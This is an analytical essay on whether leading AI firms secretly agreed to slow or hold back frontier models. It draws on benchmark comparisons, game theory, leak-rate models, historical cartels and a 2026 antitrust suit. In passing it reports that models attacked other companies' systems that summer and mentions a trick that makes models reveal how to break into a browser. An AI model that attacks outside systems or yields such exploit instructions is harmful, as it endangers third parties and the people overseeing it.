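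In July, the Chinese firm Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Developers tend to choose benchmarks that suit them, but an independent index also ranked Kimi K3 third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Opus 4.8 had been on sale for seven weeks and GPT-5.6 for one.

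Kimi K3 is the best evidence for the catching-up prediction. It arrived soon after the delays to Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, all of which gave outsiders extra time. But it is only one model, and Chinese developers have come within four months of the frontier before. A capable competitor can be expected to release a strong model now and then, even without such delays.

The test could also miss a joint slowdown. Anthropic built safeguards into Fable 5 to detect copying by rivals, and an unreleased model is even harder to copy. Holding models back could therefore slow the members' competitors too, and the gap between the two groups might barely change.

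The index also could not detect a mild slowdown quickly. Suppose the firms had agreed in January 2026 to release only three quarters of their progress. The released frontier would have risen by 10.5 points a year instead of 14. By the end of April it would have been only 1.2 points lower, a small gap compared with the uncertainty range for GPT-5.5's score alone, which runs from about 155 to 166. After two years the gap would be seven points, or six months of progress, which would be hard to miss. The evidence so far counts much more strongly against a large or long-standing slowdown than against a small one that began this year.

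Competitors outside a pact limit how long its members could hold back their models. If the members all held back for much more than four months, they would be selling products worse than free ones. Mythos Preview's 105 days came close to that limit. A secret reserve several years ahead of the public would require the outsiders to take part too, or the members to have given up most of their sales.

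### Why a long gap settles neither motive nor agreement

In the autumn of 2022, two leading firms had the most capable chat models in the world, and the public could use neither. OpenAI had GPT-4, which it was testing for safety. Anthropic had an early version of Claude and, by Amodei's account, was afraid that releasing it would start an arms race. The firms had different reasons for waiting, though anyone who knew of both models would have had reason to suspect a pact. Both models were available to customers within months of ChatGPT's success.

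The length of a gap, such as 100 days, does not show what caused it, and people tend to assume a motive. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was an exploratory version it had never meant to release. The OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated summary on an official monitoring site, stated that the company was withholding the model because of increased concerns over misalignment and cybersecurity. Those concerns are in the risk report, but the claim that they led to the release decision appears to originate in the summary. TheZvi listed several plausible reasons for not releasing the model, including specialisation, danger, and the worry that it would speed up other developers.

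Gaps that lengthen together are better evidence of an agreement than one long gap, but only slightly better when the firms have also faced the same shocks. Suppose the whole popular claim has a one-in-sixteen chance of being true, as estimated. Suppose also that, given the hacking incidents and government interventions that summer, gaps would have lengthened in 2026 with 90% probability if the claim were true and 60% if it were false. Seeing them lengthen would then raise the claim's probability from about 6% to about 9%. Raising it much further would take evidence that the shocks cannot explain, such as a firm keeping a finished and safe model off the market until its rival was ready.

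## Whether a secret slowdown could hold and stay secret

If the leading AI firms had secretly agreed to hold back finished models, each could earn more by releasing its own while the others waited. To last, a secret slowdown would have to withstand that incentive and the risk that someone who knew about the agreement would reveal it.

### The temptation to release first

Economists study such agreements as a repeated game, in which the same firms face the same choice every period. Suppose a firm earns C in each period when all the firms hold back. If it releases a better model first, it earns D for one period because it alone sells that model. Its rivals then release theirs, and it earns P in every later period while all of them race. A dollar of next period's profit is worth δ (delta) dollars to the firm today, where δ is between 0 and 1.

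A firm that always holds back earns C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). A firm that breaks ranks earns D at once and P from then on, which is worth D + δP/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as profitable if

C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives C ≥ D − δ(D − P), and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P)

If C is 10, D is 25 and P is 4, a firm that breaks the agreement gains 15 once and loses 6 in every later period. It will keep the agreement only if δ, the value it places today on a dollar next period, is at least 15/21, or about 0.71. A firm that values that dollar at 80 cents would therefore keep the agreement, while one that values it at 60 cents would break it.

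The threat of a race deters a firm only if racing would leave it worse off than the agreement did. But the first firm to release may gain a lasting lead, because customers stay with it or because it can spend the extra revenue on chips for its next model. If P is 12, which is more than C, the required δ is 15/13, or about 1.15. No δ below 1 is enough, because the firm earns more by breaking the agreement, both immediately and in every later period.

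An agreement to delay release, which is what the popular belief describes, would probably be easier to keep than an agreement to slow development. A lead in development may well last, because a strong model can help build its successor, but a firm can use its model for research and still keep a promise not to sell it. Breaking that promise would gain it a lead in sales, which seems to fade faster because rivals soon launch competing models. A delay in release would also be easier to police, because rivals see a launch the same day and can respond quickly if they have finished models of their own.

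Several complications raise the required δ. The table keeps the same profits and adds one complication at a time.

| Complication | Required δ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.71 |
| Rivals take two periods to respond instead of one | 0.85 |
| In each period there is a 10% chance that a false alarm ends the agreement | 0.79 |
| Six firms share the market instead of three | 0.87 |
| In each period there is a 20% chance that an outsider catches up | 0.89 |

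When rivals are slow to notice, a firm that breaks the agreement earns D for two periods, so δ² must reach 0.71. An AI firm could hardly hide a general release, but it might quietly offer a better model to a few large customers or add improvements to an existing product. Poor monitoring might also lead a firm to mistake a rival's honest progress for cheating and start a race, and that risk makes the agreement worth less to everyone. If the risk is 10% in each period, 0.9 × δ must reach 0.71.

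For the larger group, the table assumes that six firms split the profits that three shared before. C falls to 5 and P to 2, but a firm that breaks the agreement can still earn 25. A larger group is also more likely to include a firm that is short of money or patience.

Outsiders are the greatest difficulty for a secret slowdown in AI. If a newcomer releases an equally good model, the members lose the benefit of waiting even though none of them cheated. With these figures, if the chance of such a release exceeds two in seven per period, no δ below 1 is enough to sustain the agreement. The danger grows with the length of the delay, because open-weight models are only about four months behind.

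These profit figures are invented, and outsiders do not know the real ones. A firm that expected an accident or a backlash after release would expect a smaller D. If D were 15 instead of 25, the required δ would fall to 0.45. Fear of a backlash could therefore help sustain an agreement, although the firm that released first would keep all the extra revenue while the whole industry shared the public's anger.

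### How long people keep a secret

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated how quickly insiders expose a conspiracy. He assumed that N people know the secret, that each has the same small chance p of exposing it in any year, deliberately or by accident, and that a single leak is enough. If N stays constant, the chance that the secret comes out within t years is

L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

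The term 1 − (1 − p)^N is the chance that at least one of the N people leaks in a given year. Grimes treats this as a yearly rate of exposure, and the rest of the formula converts it into a probability of exposure within t years.

To estimate p, Grimes used three secrets that had been exposed: PRISM, the NSA's internet surveillance programme; the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left African-American men with syphilis untreated; and unsound forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. He also deliberately used high figures for the number of people involved, which lowers the estimate of p. PRISM, with 30,000 people over six years, gave the lowest rate, about 4 in a million per person per year. The FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gave a rate 60 times higher.

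A secret that 1,000 people know has about a 2% chance of coming out within five years at the lowest rate, and about an 81% chance at 100 times that rate. The higher rate is quite possible, because Grimes counted the entire staff of the NSA as knowing about PRISM. If only 300 of them knew, his method would give a rate 100 times higher. The table also applies his formula to smaller groups.

| People who know | Chance of exposure in five years at about 4 in a million | Chance at 100 times that rate |
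|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.04% | 4% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 81% |

In the original paper, Grimes mistakenly applied a formula for a constant leak rate to groups that shrank as their members died. As a result, some of his curves showed that the chance a secret had already come out fell over time, which is impossible. The writer Martin Robbins was among those who objected within days, in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016). The journal's handling editor expected the conclusions to survive, and Robbins replied that this was itself a reason to question the method. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the constant rate with one added up over time. The results for groups of constant size, including those in the table, did not change.

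The weak data are a more serious problem than the algebra. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, complained that Grimes had only three cases and had guessed how many people were involved in each. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the philosopher Kurtis Hagen added that all three secrets had come out, and that nobody can count the secrets that never came out. He also cited M Dentith, who noted that the people who exposed the three secrets had not been conspirators. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, reported misconduct at the FBI laboratory but had taken no part in it.

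Studying only exposed secrets overstates how likely people are to leak, while counting everyone at an institution understates it. Nobody knows which error is larger, so the formula is more useful for comparing groups of different sizes than for predicting when a particular secret will come out.

Only a few executives and lawyers would need to know about a pact between AI firms to hold back models. Thousands of employees may know that an unreleased model exists, because they use it at work, but they wouldn't have to know that a rival had promised to hold back too. The few who knew could tell everyone else that the model needed more safety testing or that chips were short. The leak about Mythos Preview shows that the existence of a model is hard to hide, but it is weak evidence about whether 20 executives could keep such a pact secret.

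The strength of the objection that "someone would have talked" depends on how many people know and how readily they leak, including how willing AI firms' staff are to blow the whistle. Suppose someone gives the whole popular claim a one-in-sixteen chance, then learns that nobody has exposed the pact in five years. If a real pact would have had an 81% chance of being exposed in that time, the silence lowers the claim's probability to about one in 80. If the chance of exposure would have been only 2%, the probability stays at about one in 16.

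Hagen makes two further points that help those who believe in a pact. A confession does not always end a conspiracy, because people may not believe it, and many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy. If firms agreed to delay one model for six months, they would have succeeded even if the public found out a year later.

### Carmakers and cleaner engines

The best-documented American accusation that rivals jointly held back a technology involves pollution controls for cars. On 10 January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, accusing them of conspiring since 1953 to delay these controls. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported that the suit named seven smaller manufacturers as co-conspirators, and that the federal government had encouraged carmakers to work together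 on the problem.

Fifteen states made similar accusations the following year in the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970). They alleged that the firms had agreed to install pollution controls only on a common date, to limit publicity about their research, and, at least three times, to try to delay installation. In 1961, according to the states, the firms delayed installing a device that feeds escaping engine gases back into the engine. They could have installed it nationwide for the 1962 model year, and some were willing to, but they agreed to wait until 1963 outside California.

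The carmakers cooperated openly. A Chrysler vice president praised the cooperation in a speech in 1955, the year they agreed to share their patents on pollution controls. But they allegedly hid that they were using it to delay those controls. Outsiders came to suspect this because so little progress followed. Pop History Dig's *Smog Conspiracy* recounts that S. Smith Griswold, a Los Angeles pollution official, complained in June 1964 that the arrangement seemed to guarantee that no manufacturer would "break ranks". Ralph Nader, then a young lawyer, told him and the Justice Department that it might violate antitrust law.

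Nobody ever proved the conspiracy in court. A grand jury heard evidence for 18 months and returned no indictment. The government settled the case in October 1969 without a trial, and the firms would not admit liability, according to the U.S. District Court's *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). The settlement banned agreements to delay pollution controls, and the U.S. District Court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) kept that ban for another five years. States and cities later sued, but they conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue, according to *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*. A judge dismissed most of those suits in 1973.

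The public saw some of the evidence only because of a leak. In May 1971 Representative Phillip Burton placed a confidential Justice Department memorandum in the Congressional Record. The memorandum recommended criminal charges and quoted the firms' own papers. In a 1954 document, the trade association described a discussion of whether a firm that found a good device should tell the others or say nothing and then "scoop" them. Most of those present disliked the second option. Later that year a Ford engineering supervisor wrote that, whatever the lawyers decided about cooperation, it would not hurt Ford "to be competitively prepared".

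Ford broke with the other firms in 1957 by boasting to the press about an exhaust device, and they rebuked it, according to Pop History Dig. But Ford had little to gain from cheating because drivers would not pay for cleaner exhaust. In the Congressional Record, a General Motors research manager wrote that developing such devices "cannot be justified on a business basis". In the repeated game, the payoff from defecting (D) was hardly larger than the payoff from cooperating (C), and firms in that position can keep an agreement for many years.

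Outside companies ended one of the delays. California's law required exhaust controls starting about a year after the state approved two devices. By early 1964 the carmakers were looking for ways to postpone the requirement, and Ford said it could not be ready before the 1967 model year. In June the state approved four devices from companies that did not make cars. Two months later the carmakers agreed to meet the requirement for 1966 models, using a method of their own that Chrysler had known about since 1957.

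AI firms have much more to gain from breaking an agreement to slow down than the carmakers in the smog case did, because customers pay for better models. They also face outside competitors who can sell directly to the public, whereas a maker of exhaust devices needed a carmaker or a law to get its product onto new cars. Still, the smog case shows that rivals can describe their cooperation as a public service while allegedly using it to delay a technology, and that outsiders may need more than ten years to bring a case.

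European regulators obtained a clearer result in 2021, when they found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, had coordinated the size of their tanks for AdBlue, a fluid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust, and the distance a car could travel between refills. According to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), this lasted from 25 June 2009 to 1 October 2014. DieselNet explains that the coordination removed the firms' uncertainty about whether a rival would clean exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. European regulators had never before banned a cartel solely for restricting technical development.

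JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen* (2021) reports that the inquiry into the cartel began when Daimler, one of its members, applied for leniency, and that inspectors visited the firms in October 2017. The visits came more than eight years after the coordination began and three years after it ended. IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021) reports that all the firms acknowledged their part and that Daimler paid no fine because it had revealed the cartel. Volkswagen had to pay nearly €500 million and BMW about €375 million, according to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021).

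Leniency gives members of a secret agreement a second way to betray each other, because a firm can keep its product off the market as promised and still report its partners. AI firms that sell in Europe would face the same temptation, especially if they feared another firm was about to confess first.

Much of what the German carmakers discussed was acceptable. The European Commission saw no reason to pursue them over a common filler neck for AdBlue tanks, quality standards for the fluid, or a joint position on future laws. Margrethe Vestager, who was in charge of competition policy, said the case was about "how legitimate cooperation went wrong". The regular meetings on safety standards that AI firms agreed to in the White House accord are also legitimate in themselves.

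### Secrets that researchers kept for governments

In the 1970s IBM kept a discovery about encryption secret for the sake of national security. By 1974 its engineers, who were designing what became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), knew about differential cryptanalysis, an attack that compares how pairs of slightly different messages change during encryption. The US government adopted DES in 1977. Coppersmith, one of the designers, explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team strengthened DES against the attack but decided not to publish it after discussions with the NSA. The attack worked against many ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries if IBM had published it. The journalist Steven Levy goes further and says that the NSA asked IBM for secrecy, according to an encyclopedia article that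 SolarSPELL reproduces.

The secret lasted about 16 years and ended through other researchers' work, not a leak. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began working independently on the same idea in 1988, and other researchers had published versions of it by 1990. In 1994, Coppersmith confirmed that IBM had known about it all along. He named ten developers, including himself. If only those ten had known, Grimes's formula would give a 6% chance of exposure over 16 years even at the higher rate, so their silence would be unsurprising. But some consultants and NSA staff must also have known.

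Outsiders noticed that IBM was keeping its design rules for DES secret. Many suspected that the secrecy hid a deliberate weakness in DES, but publishing the rules would have revealed a strength. People who correctly sense that an AI firm is hiding something can also be wrong about the reason.

IBM's silence is the closest precedent for the NSA's request about cryptography research in 2026, but a similar silence would probably be much shorter now. IBM was more than a decade ahead of academic researchers, while OpenAI and Anthropic found cryptographic weaknesses separately, and other developers will probably soon have models that can do the same. IBM's case is also quite different from keeping a useful product off the market, because IBM kept an attack secret while the public got the stronger product.

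Physicists tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret before any government ordered them to. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, urged colleagues to stop publishing results that might help Germany build a bomb. The effort ended that spring because one group, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris, refused and published its results. The physicists in New York then published too.

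The second attempt worked better. In the spring of 1940 the American physicist Gregory Breit proposed that a committee of the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, review sensitive papers before journals printed them. Henry Smyth's official 1945 history of the atomic bomb project describes the arrangement as purely voluntary and very successful. It did not stop every sensitive paper at first, since *Physical Review* printed one that June on the discovery of element 93, a step towards plutonium. The government soon took over most fission research and imposed military secrecy. The public learned of the physicists' work in August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima and published Smyth's history.

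The physicists' restraint lasted about five years and involved far more people than IBM's secret. The physicists shared a fear of Germany, and they gave up scientific credit rather than sales. The committee could also easily stop papers at the journals. AI firms publish on their own websites, so a similar committee would need every firm's consent.

Silence can reveal a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from American and British journals. He concluded that the research had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all stopped reporting progress at once, their competitors would draw a similar conclusion. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic spent the autumn of 2026 publicising what their unreleased models had proved.

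## The 2026 antitrust lawsuit and the legal test for an agreement

American courts have long had to decide whether rivals agreed to act the same way or did so independently. In September 2026, four chatbot subscribers asked a federal court to decide this about the leading AI firms. Their main evidence is an essay and three replies, all publicly available online.

### The subscribers' case

The subscribers sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX) and Google on 18 September in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, which the defendants develop. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. The suit is still a proposed class action because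 a judge must approve their lawyers' hope to represent paying subscribers across the country.

The subscribers accuse the firms of agreeing to slow AI development, in violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. They argue that the firms coordinated largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis all answered Amodei's essay, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal on AI*. They also claim that the companies had begun talking months earlier, and cite "Pacing the Frontier", the open letter of July, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal To Slow AI* (2026) reported. The letter described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The subscribers can therefore argue that a firm whose senior staff signed the letter would slow down only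 if it was counting on the others to do the same.

The subscribers claim that they get less for their money. According to the Russian report *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google и SpaceXAI обвинили в сговоре для замедления развития ИИ* (2026), they treat the slowdown as a limit on output because the services improve more slowly while the price stays the same. They want the judge to certify the class, prohibit the coordination and declare that the firms broke federal law.

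*Chatbot subscribers accuse AI giants of antitrust law breach* (So, 2026) reports that the subscribers support any company's independent decision to slow down for safety. They also don't object to firms asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. They complain that the firms took a "shortcut" by replacing each company's own responsibility with collective restraint. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety.

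The subscribers can concede that the lobbying was lawful without weakening their case much. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that rivals may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would restrict competition. The July letter was a request to the US government, so signing it was probably lawful in itself. The subscribers can still try to use the letter as evidence of what the firms intended.

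None of the four companies immediately answered the Associated Press's request for comment. SpaceXAI then asked to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, a private procedure that many companies write into their customer terms. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the subscribers urged the judge on 27 October to refuse. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026), published on 16 November, reports that the judge denied the request to separate. That decision keeps SpaceXAI in the case with the others, but it doesn't settle whether the four firms agreed on anything.

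Plaintiffs who avoid arbitration can still lose on the law. In another case, ChatGPT users accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud computing. A federal judge in California refused to send the claims to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

The subscribers' suit, which accuses the industry of slowing down, is easy to confuse with one that four nonprofit groups filed in a California state court in November. The two suits came within two months of each other. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reported that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the same four companies, and Meta, from developing or deploying new models.

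### How courts tell an agreement from parallel conduct

Section 1 prohibits any "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade, each of which requires at least two parties. A firm that decides on its own to delay a model does not violate section 1, regardless of its motive or the length of the delay.

Cases are difficult when rivals behave alike without a contract. Suppose that Alder and Birch, the invented firms from earlier, each have a finished model. Alder announces that it will wait three months. Birch thinks that a launch would start an expensive race, so it waits too. This is tacit collusion, which is generally lawful, though customers are no better off than if the firms had signed a contract. Now suppose Alder announces that it will wait if Birch does, and Birch replies that it will. The two have made an agreement, even though they never met and said everything in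 public. A court would find it much harder to classify a third version, in which Alder publishes an essay arguing that both firms should wait and Birch says this is a good idea.

The American Antitrust Institute's *Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) criticizes some commentators for confusing tacit collusion with tacit agreement. A tacit agreement is unspoken but still counts as an agreement under section 1, while tacit collusion may not. Judge Richard Posner and others have argued that the law should treat much of tacit collusion as tacit agreement. On their view, a firm that raises its price makes an implicit offer, and rivals that match the increase accept it. Alder's announcement and Birch's matching delay would count as an agreement by the same reasoning, but the argument remains much debated.

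The usual reason for tolerating tacit collusion is that any rule against it would also deter sensible independent behaviour. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, explains that parallel conduct alone is ambiguous, because each firm may have responded rationally to the same change in the market. Sethi thinks this tolerance should not extend to collusion by algorithms. For AI firms, the tolerance leaves a large gap between what the public might call collusion and what the law forbids. Each firm may wait because releasing first would start a race, and that reasoning could sustain a secret pact but can also keep firms waiting when none of them has promised anything.

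*Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007) determines how much plaintiffs must allege before they can make companies accused of colluding hand over internal documents. Telephone and internet subscribers had sued the large regional phone companies, which had stayed out of one another's territories after a 1996 law opened the market. The subscribers inferred from this that the companies had an agreement. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed because a complaint must contain enough facts, assumed to be true, to make an agreement plausible and not just conceivable. The complaint fell short because each company had an obvious reason of its own to stay in the territory where it had long been a monopolist, and to expect its neighbours to do the same.

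The phone subscribers also relied on a public remark by the chief executive of one company, who had said that competing in a neighbour's territory might bring in quick money, "but that doesn't make it right". Their complaint still failed, because an executive can publicly disapprove of competing without having promised a rival anything.

Plaintiffs who rely on parallel conduct therefore also need "plus factors", facts that fit an agreement much better than they fit independent decisions. One is an act that would be against a firm's interest if it acted alone but would make sense if its rivals had promised to do the same. Another is a private exchange of plans between rivals. Courts also consider whether the firms had a common motive and whether they all changed course abruptly at the same time.

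An opportunity to conspire is not enough to show an agreement. In *In re Musical Instruments and Equipment Antitrust Litigation* (2015), guitar buyers accused manufacturers of agreeing on minimum advertised prices, citing their attendance at the same trade association meetings. The federal appeals court for the western states, whose decisions bind the court in the AI case, upheld the dismissal of the buyers' claims. It reasoned that the manufacturers had adopted similar policies over several years, and that each had its own reasons to give in to pressure from the same powerful retailer.

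Slow, uneven adoption also hurt the plaintiffs in two recent cases about pricing software. According to Mealey's *Antitrust, Algorithms, And AI*, the judges faulted the claims because the defendants had adopted the software over many years, the plaintiffs did not allege that the defendants exchanged confidential information through it, and each defendant remained free to reject its recommendations.

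*Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) is a more helpful precedent for the AI subscribers. The manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight on each letter, and demanded that they impose minimum ticket prices on cheaper cinemas. The distributors largely complied. Nobody proved that they had discussed it with one another, but the Supreme Court found a conspiracy because each knew that the plan called for joint action and went along with it. So an open proposal to a group of rivals can lead to an unlawful agreement if they accept it by their conduct.

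### Outright bans and the rule of reason

Once plaintiffs prove an agreement, the court has to decide whether it was an unreasonable restraint of trade. Courts condemn naked restraints, such as price fixing, "per se", without measuring their effects, because their only purpose is to suppress competition. Courts judge other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

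The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a limit on output, and that even a compelling safety argument would probably not save a naked limit. The firm says a court would view a promise to "collectively slow capability development" very differently from a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable.

The Supreme Court has twice rejected arguments that resemble the case for a joint slowdown. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that engineers could not make an exception because they thought competition unsafe. The AI subscribers similarly argue that competitors may not "decide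 among themselves that competition is too dangerous". In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers for poor defendants in Washington refused new cases until the city raised their fees. They argued that better pay would mean better representation, but the Court held the boycott illegal per se.

However, the automatic ban does not cover every limit on output. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a cap on televised college football games, because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some rules. The Court still struck down the cap. AI firms could argue that common safety tests are similarly necessary for a market that customers can trust. That argument would be harder to make for a cap on the speed of progress, because each firm can sell a chatbot without such a cap.

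A court would therefore treat the parts of Amodei's plan differently. Holland & Knight mentions limits on the computing power that firms use for training, on the structure of training runs, and on the use of AI to improve AI. A shared cap on computing power looks most like a naked limit on output. A checkpoint is harder to classify. In Holland & Knight's example, a model that could exploit software flaws at a certain success rate would have to pass alignment tests before its developer continued. If every developer could take the tests as soon as it was ready, the checkpoint would restrict unsafe products more than output, and a court might well apply the rule of reason. If the developers also agreed that none of them would pass before June, they would be using the safety tests to hide an agreement on timing.

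Hosting embedded evaluators requires no promise from a rival at all, so Anthropic could commit to it alone without raising the question.

### The test applied to 12 September

Most plaintiffs in such cases can prove that rivals behaved alike but struggle to show that they communicated. The AI subscribers can point to public communication on X, but the four firms have not clearly acted alike since then.

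| Evidence | What the subscribers can argue | What the firms can argue |
|---|---|---|
| Own interest | A firm that slowed alone would lose customers, staff and its technical lead | OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed alone, and accidents had given both a reason |
| Motive | A joint slowdown would spare all four an expensive race | Rivals in almost any industry could save money by competing less |
| Contact | Staff signed one letter, and three leaders answered a rival's proposal | The letter was a petition to the government, and the replies were public comments on policy |
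| Timing | All three replies came within nine hours | Google went on to release four models that autumn |
| Terms | Everyone endorsed the same aim | Nobody named a date, a model or a rate of progress |

Altman's explanation may be the subscribers' best evidence. He wrote that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and the subscribers accuse the firms of agreeing that it "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce". The phrases sound alike, but Altman's compares progress with what is possible, not with what competition would produce. A firm that spends heavily on monitoring progresses more slowly than it could, but it might spend as much even under fierce competition if customers refused to buy from a firm whose models kept breaking into other companies. Altman's sentence is an admission only if he meant that OpenAI would go more slowly because its rivals would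 too.

The case also differs by defendant. Altman promised only to admit embedded evaluators, which a firm can lawfully do alone. He added that pacing had been a main topic of discussion within OpenAI for weeks, which suggests the company was already considering it before the essay appeared. Musk promised nothing in his reply. Hassabis said the details still needed to be worked out, which would be an unusual thing to say about a deal he had just made.

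The firms will probably stress this lack of detail. Judge Amit Mehta recently rejected a claim that Google had an implied agreement to send search traffic to publishers in exchange for their articles. Press Gazette's *Penske AI Overviews lawsuit dismissed because 'no formal bargain' struck with Google* quotes his remark that "an expectation is not an agreement". He wanted the publishers to state at least the essential terms, such as a price or quantity. His ruling does not bind a court in California, and it concerned a company and its suppliers, whereas rivals can break the law with a much vaguer understanding. But the AI subscribers would still have to explain what each firm had agreed to do.

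The subscribers also have to connect the alleged agreement to a harm of their own. An agreement can violate section 1 before anyone carries it out, but private plaintiffs must show that it injured them or, if they want an injunction, that it threatens to. No delay is known to have depended on a rival's promise, so the subscribers will probably rely on the threat of injury and argue that they asked the judge to stop the coordination before it made their chatbots worse.

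Plaintiffs have got past the first stage before by citing public statements. After Delta and AirTran both introduced a fee for a first checked bag in 2008, passengers accused them of coordinating it, partly through remarks to investors. A judge let the case go ahead in 2010. In 2017, after the airlines had produced their records, the court ruled for them without a trial, and an appeals court agreed. The AI subscribers' case looks weaker, especially against Google and SpaceXAI, because they have nothing as definite as a fee that both airlines began charging within weeks of each other.

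Even a complete victory for the subscribers would not prove the popular belief, because an agreement can be unlawful without being secret. The engineers in the 1978 case had printed their ban on competitive bidding in their code of ethics. If a court found that the AI firms had made an agreement on 12 September, it would be one they had announced to millions of people and justified by the danger of losing control of AI. It would also concern development more than release. The firms could also win because their posts were too vague to count as promises, but that would not show what they had said to each other elsewhere.

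### The reported private safety talks

OpenAI has reportedly also held private talks about safety with Anthropic and Google. The talks matter more to hidden coordination than the posts do, because outsiders cannot read what the participants said. They also give the subscribers something closer to a conventional plus factor. But private contact between rivals is common and mostly lawful, so a court would need to know what the companies discussed.

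According to an article on the legal news site Mondaq, AI firms that tell each other about weaknesses in their models, kinds of misuse, accidents or defences resemble companies that share warnings about computer viruses. AI firms come closer to breaking the law when they discuss what their models can do, when they will release them, how much they are investing in training, or how fast they should innovate.

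A single conversation can easily cross that line. Suppose an OpenAI engineer warns Google that a trick makes models reveal how to break into a browser. Google can repair its own model the same day. If the engineer adds that OpenAI will not release its next model before March because of the problem, Google learns that it can launch without competition until March, or that it can safely wait. A plaintiff would want to find this kind of exchange, even if the engineer's second remark was honest. The German carmakers also began with legitimate technical meetings.

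The subscribers could argue that the talks explain why three rivals endorsed a complicated proposal within hours. The firms could reply that they had good reason to talk after their models attacked other companies that summer, and that one firm's safety problem can affect everyone. Both inferences are reasonable. The privacy of the talks adds very little support to either, since engineers would not discuss an unrepaired weakness in public.

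Rivals can also coordinate through a shared intermediary without talking to each other. Hovenkamp's *Algorithmic Price Fixing* describes how an exchange of information becomes a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy when competitors each agree with a common agent to charge the price it recommends. Landlords faced this accusation over their use of RealPage, a software company that collected their confidential rents and suggested what to charge. METR, which has examined internal models at several AI firms, could in theory become such a hub if it told each firm how far its rivals had progressed and recommended a common pace. Nothing suggests that it has done so, and assessing each firm separately is different from coordinating them. Still, a program that embeds evaluators in AI firms would need strict rules about what information they may carry from one firm to another.

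### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei anticipated the legal problem in his September essay, in which he asked the US government to mediate discussions between AI firms "or at least enable" them. He wrote that officials would not have to take part but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes him as referring to "the work of providing this confidence".

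The two men may both be right, because they were discussing different things. Existing law allows OpenAI to monitor its models, give evaluators access and warn rivals about a weakness. An agreement among firms to limit how fast they improve their models is much riskier, as Amodei acknowledged.

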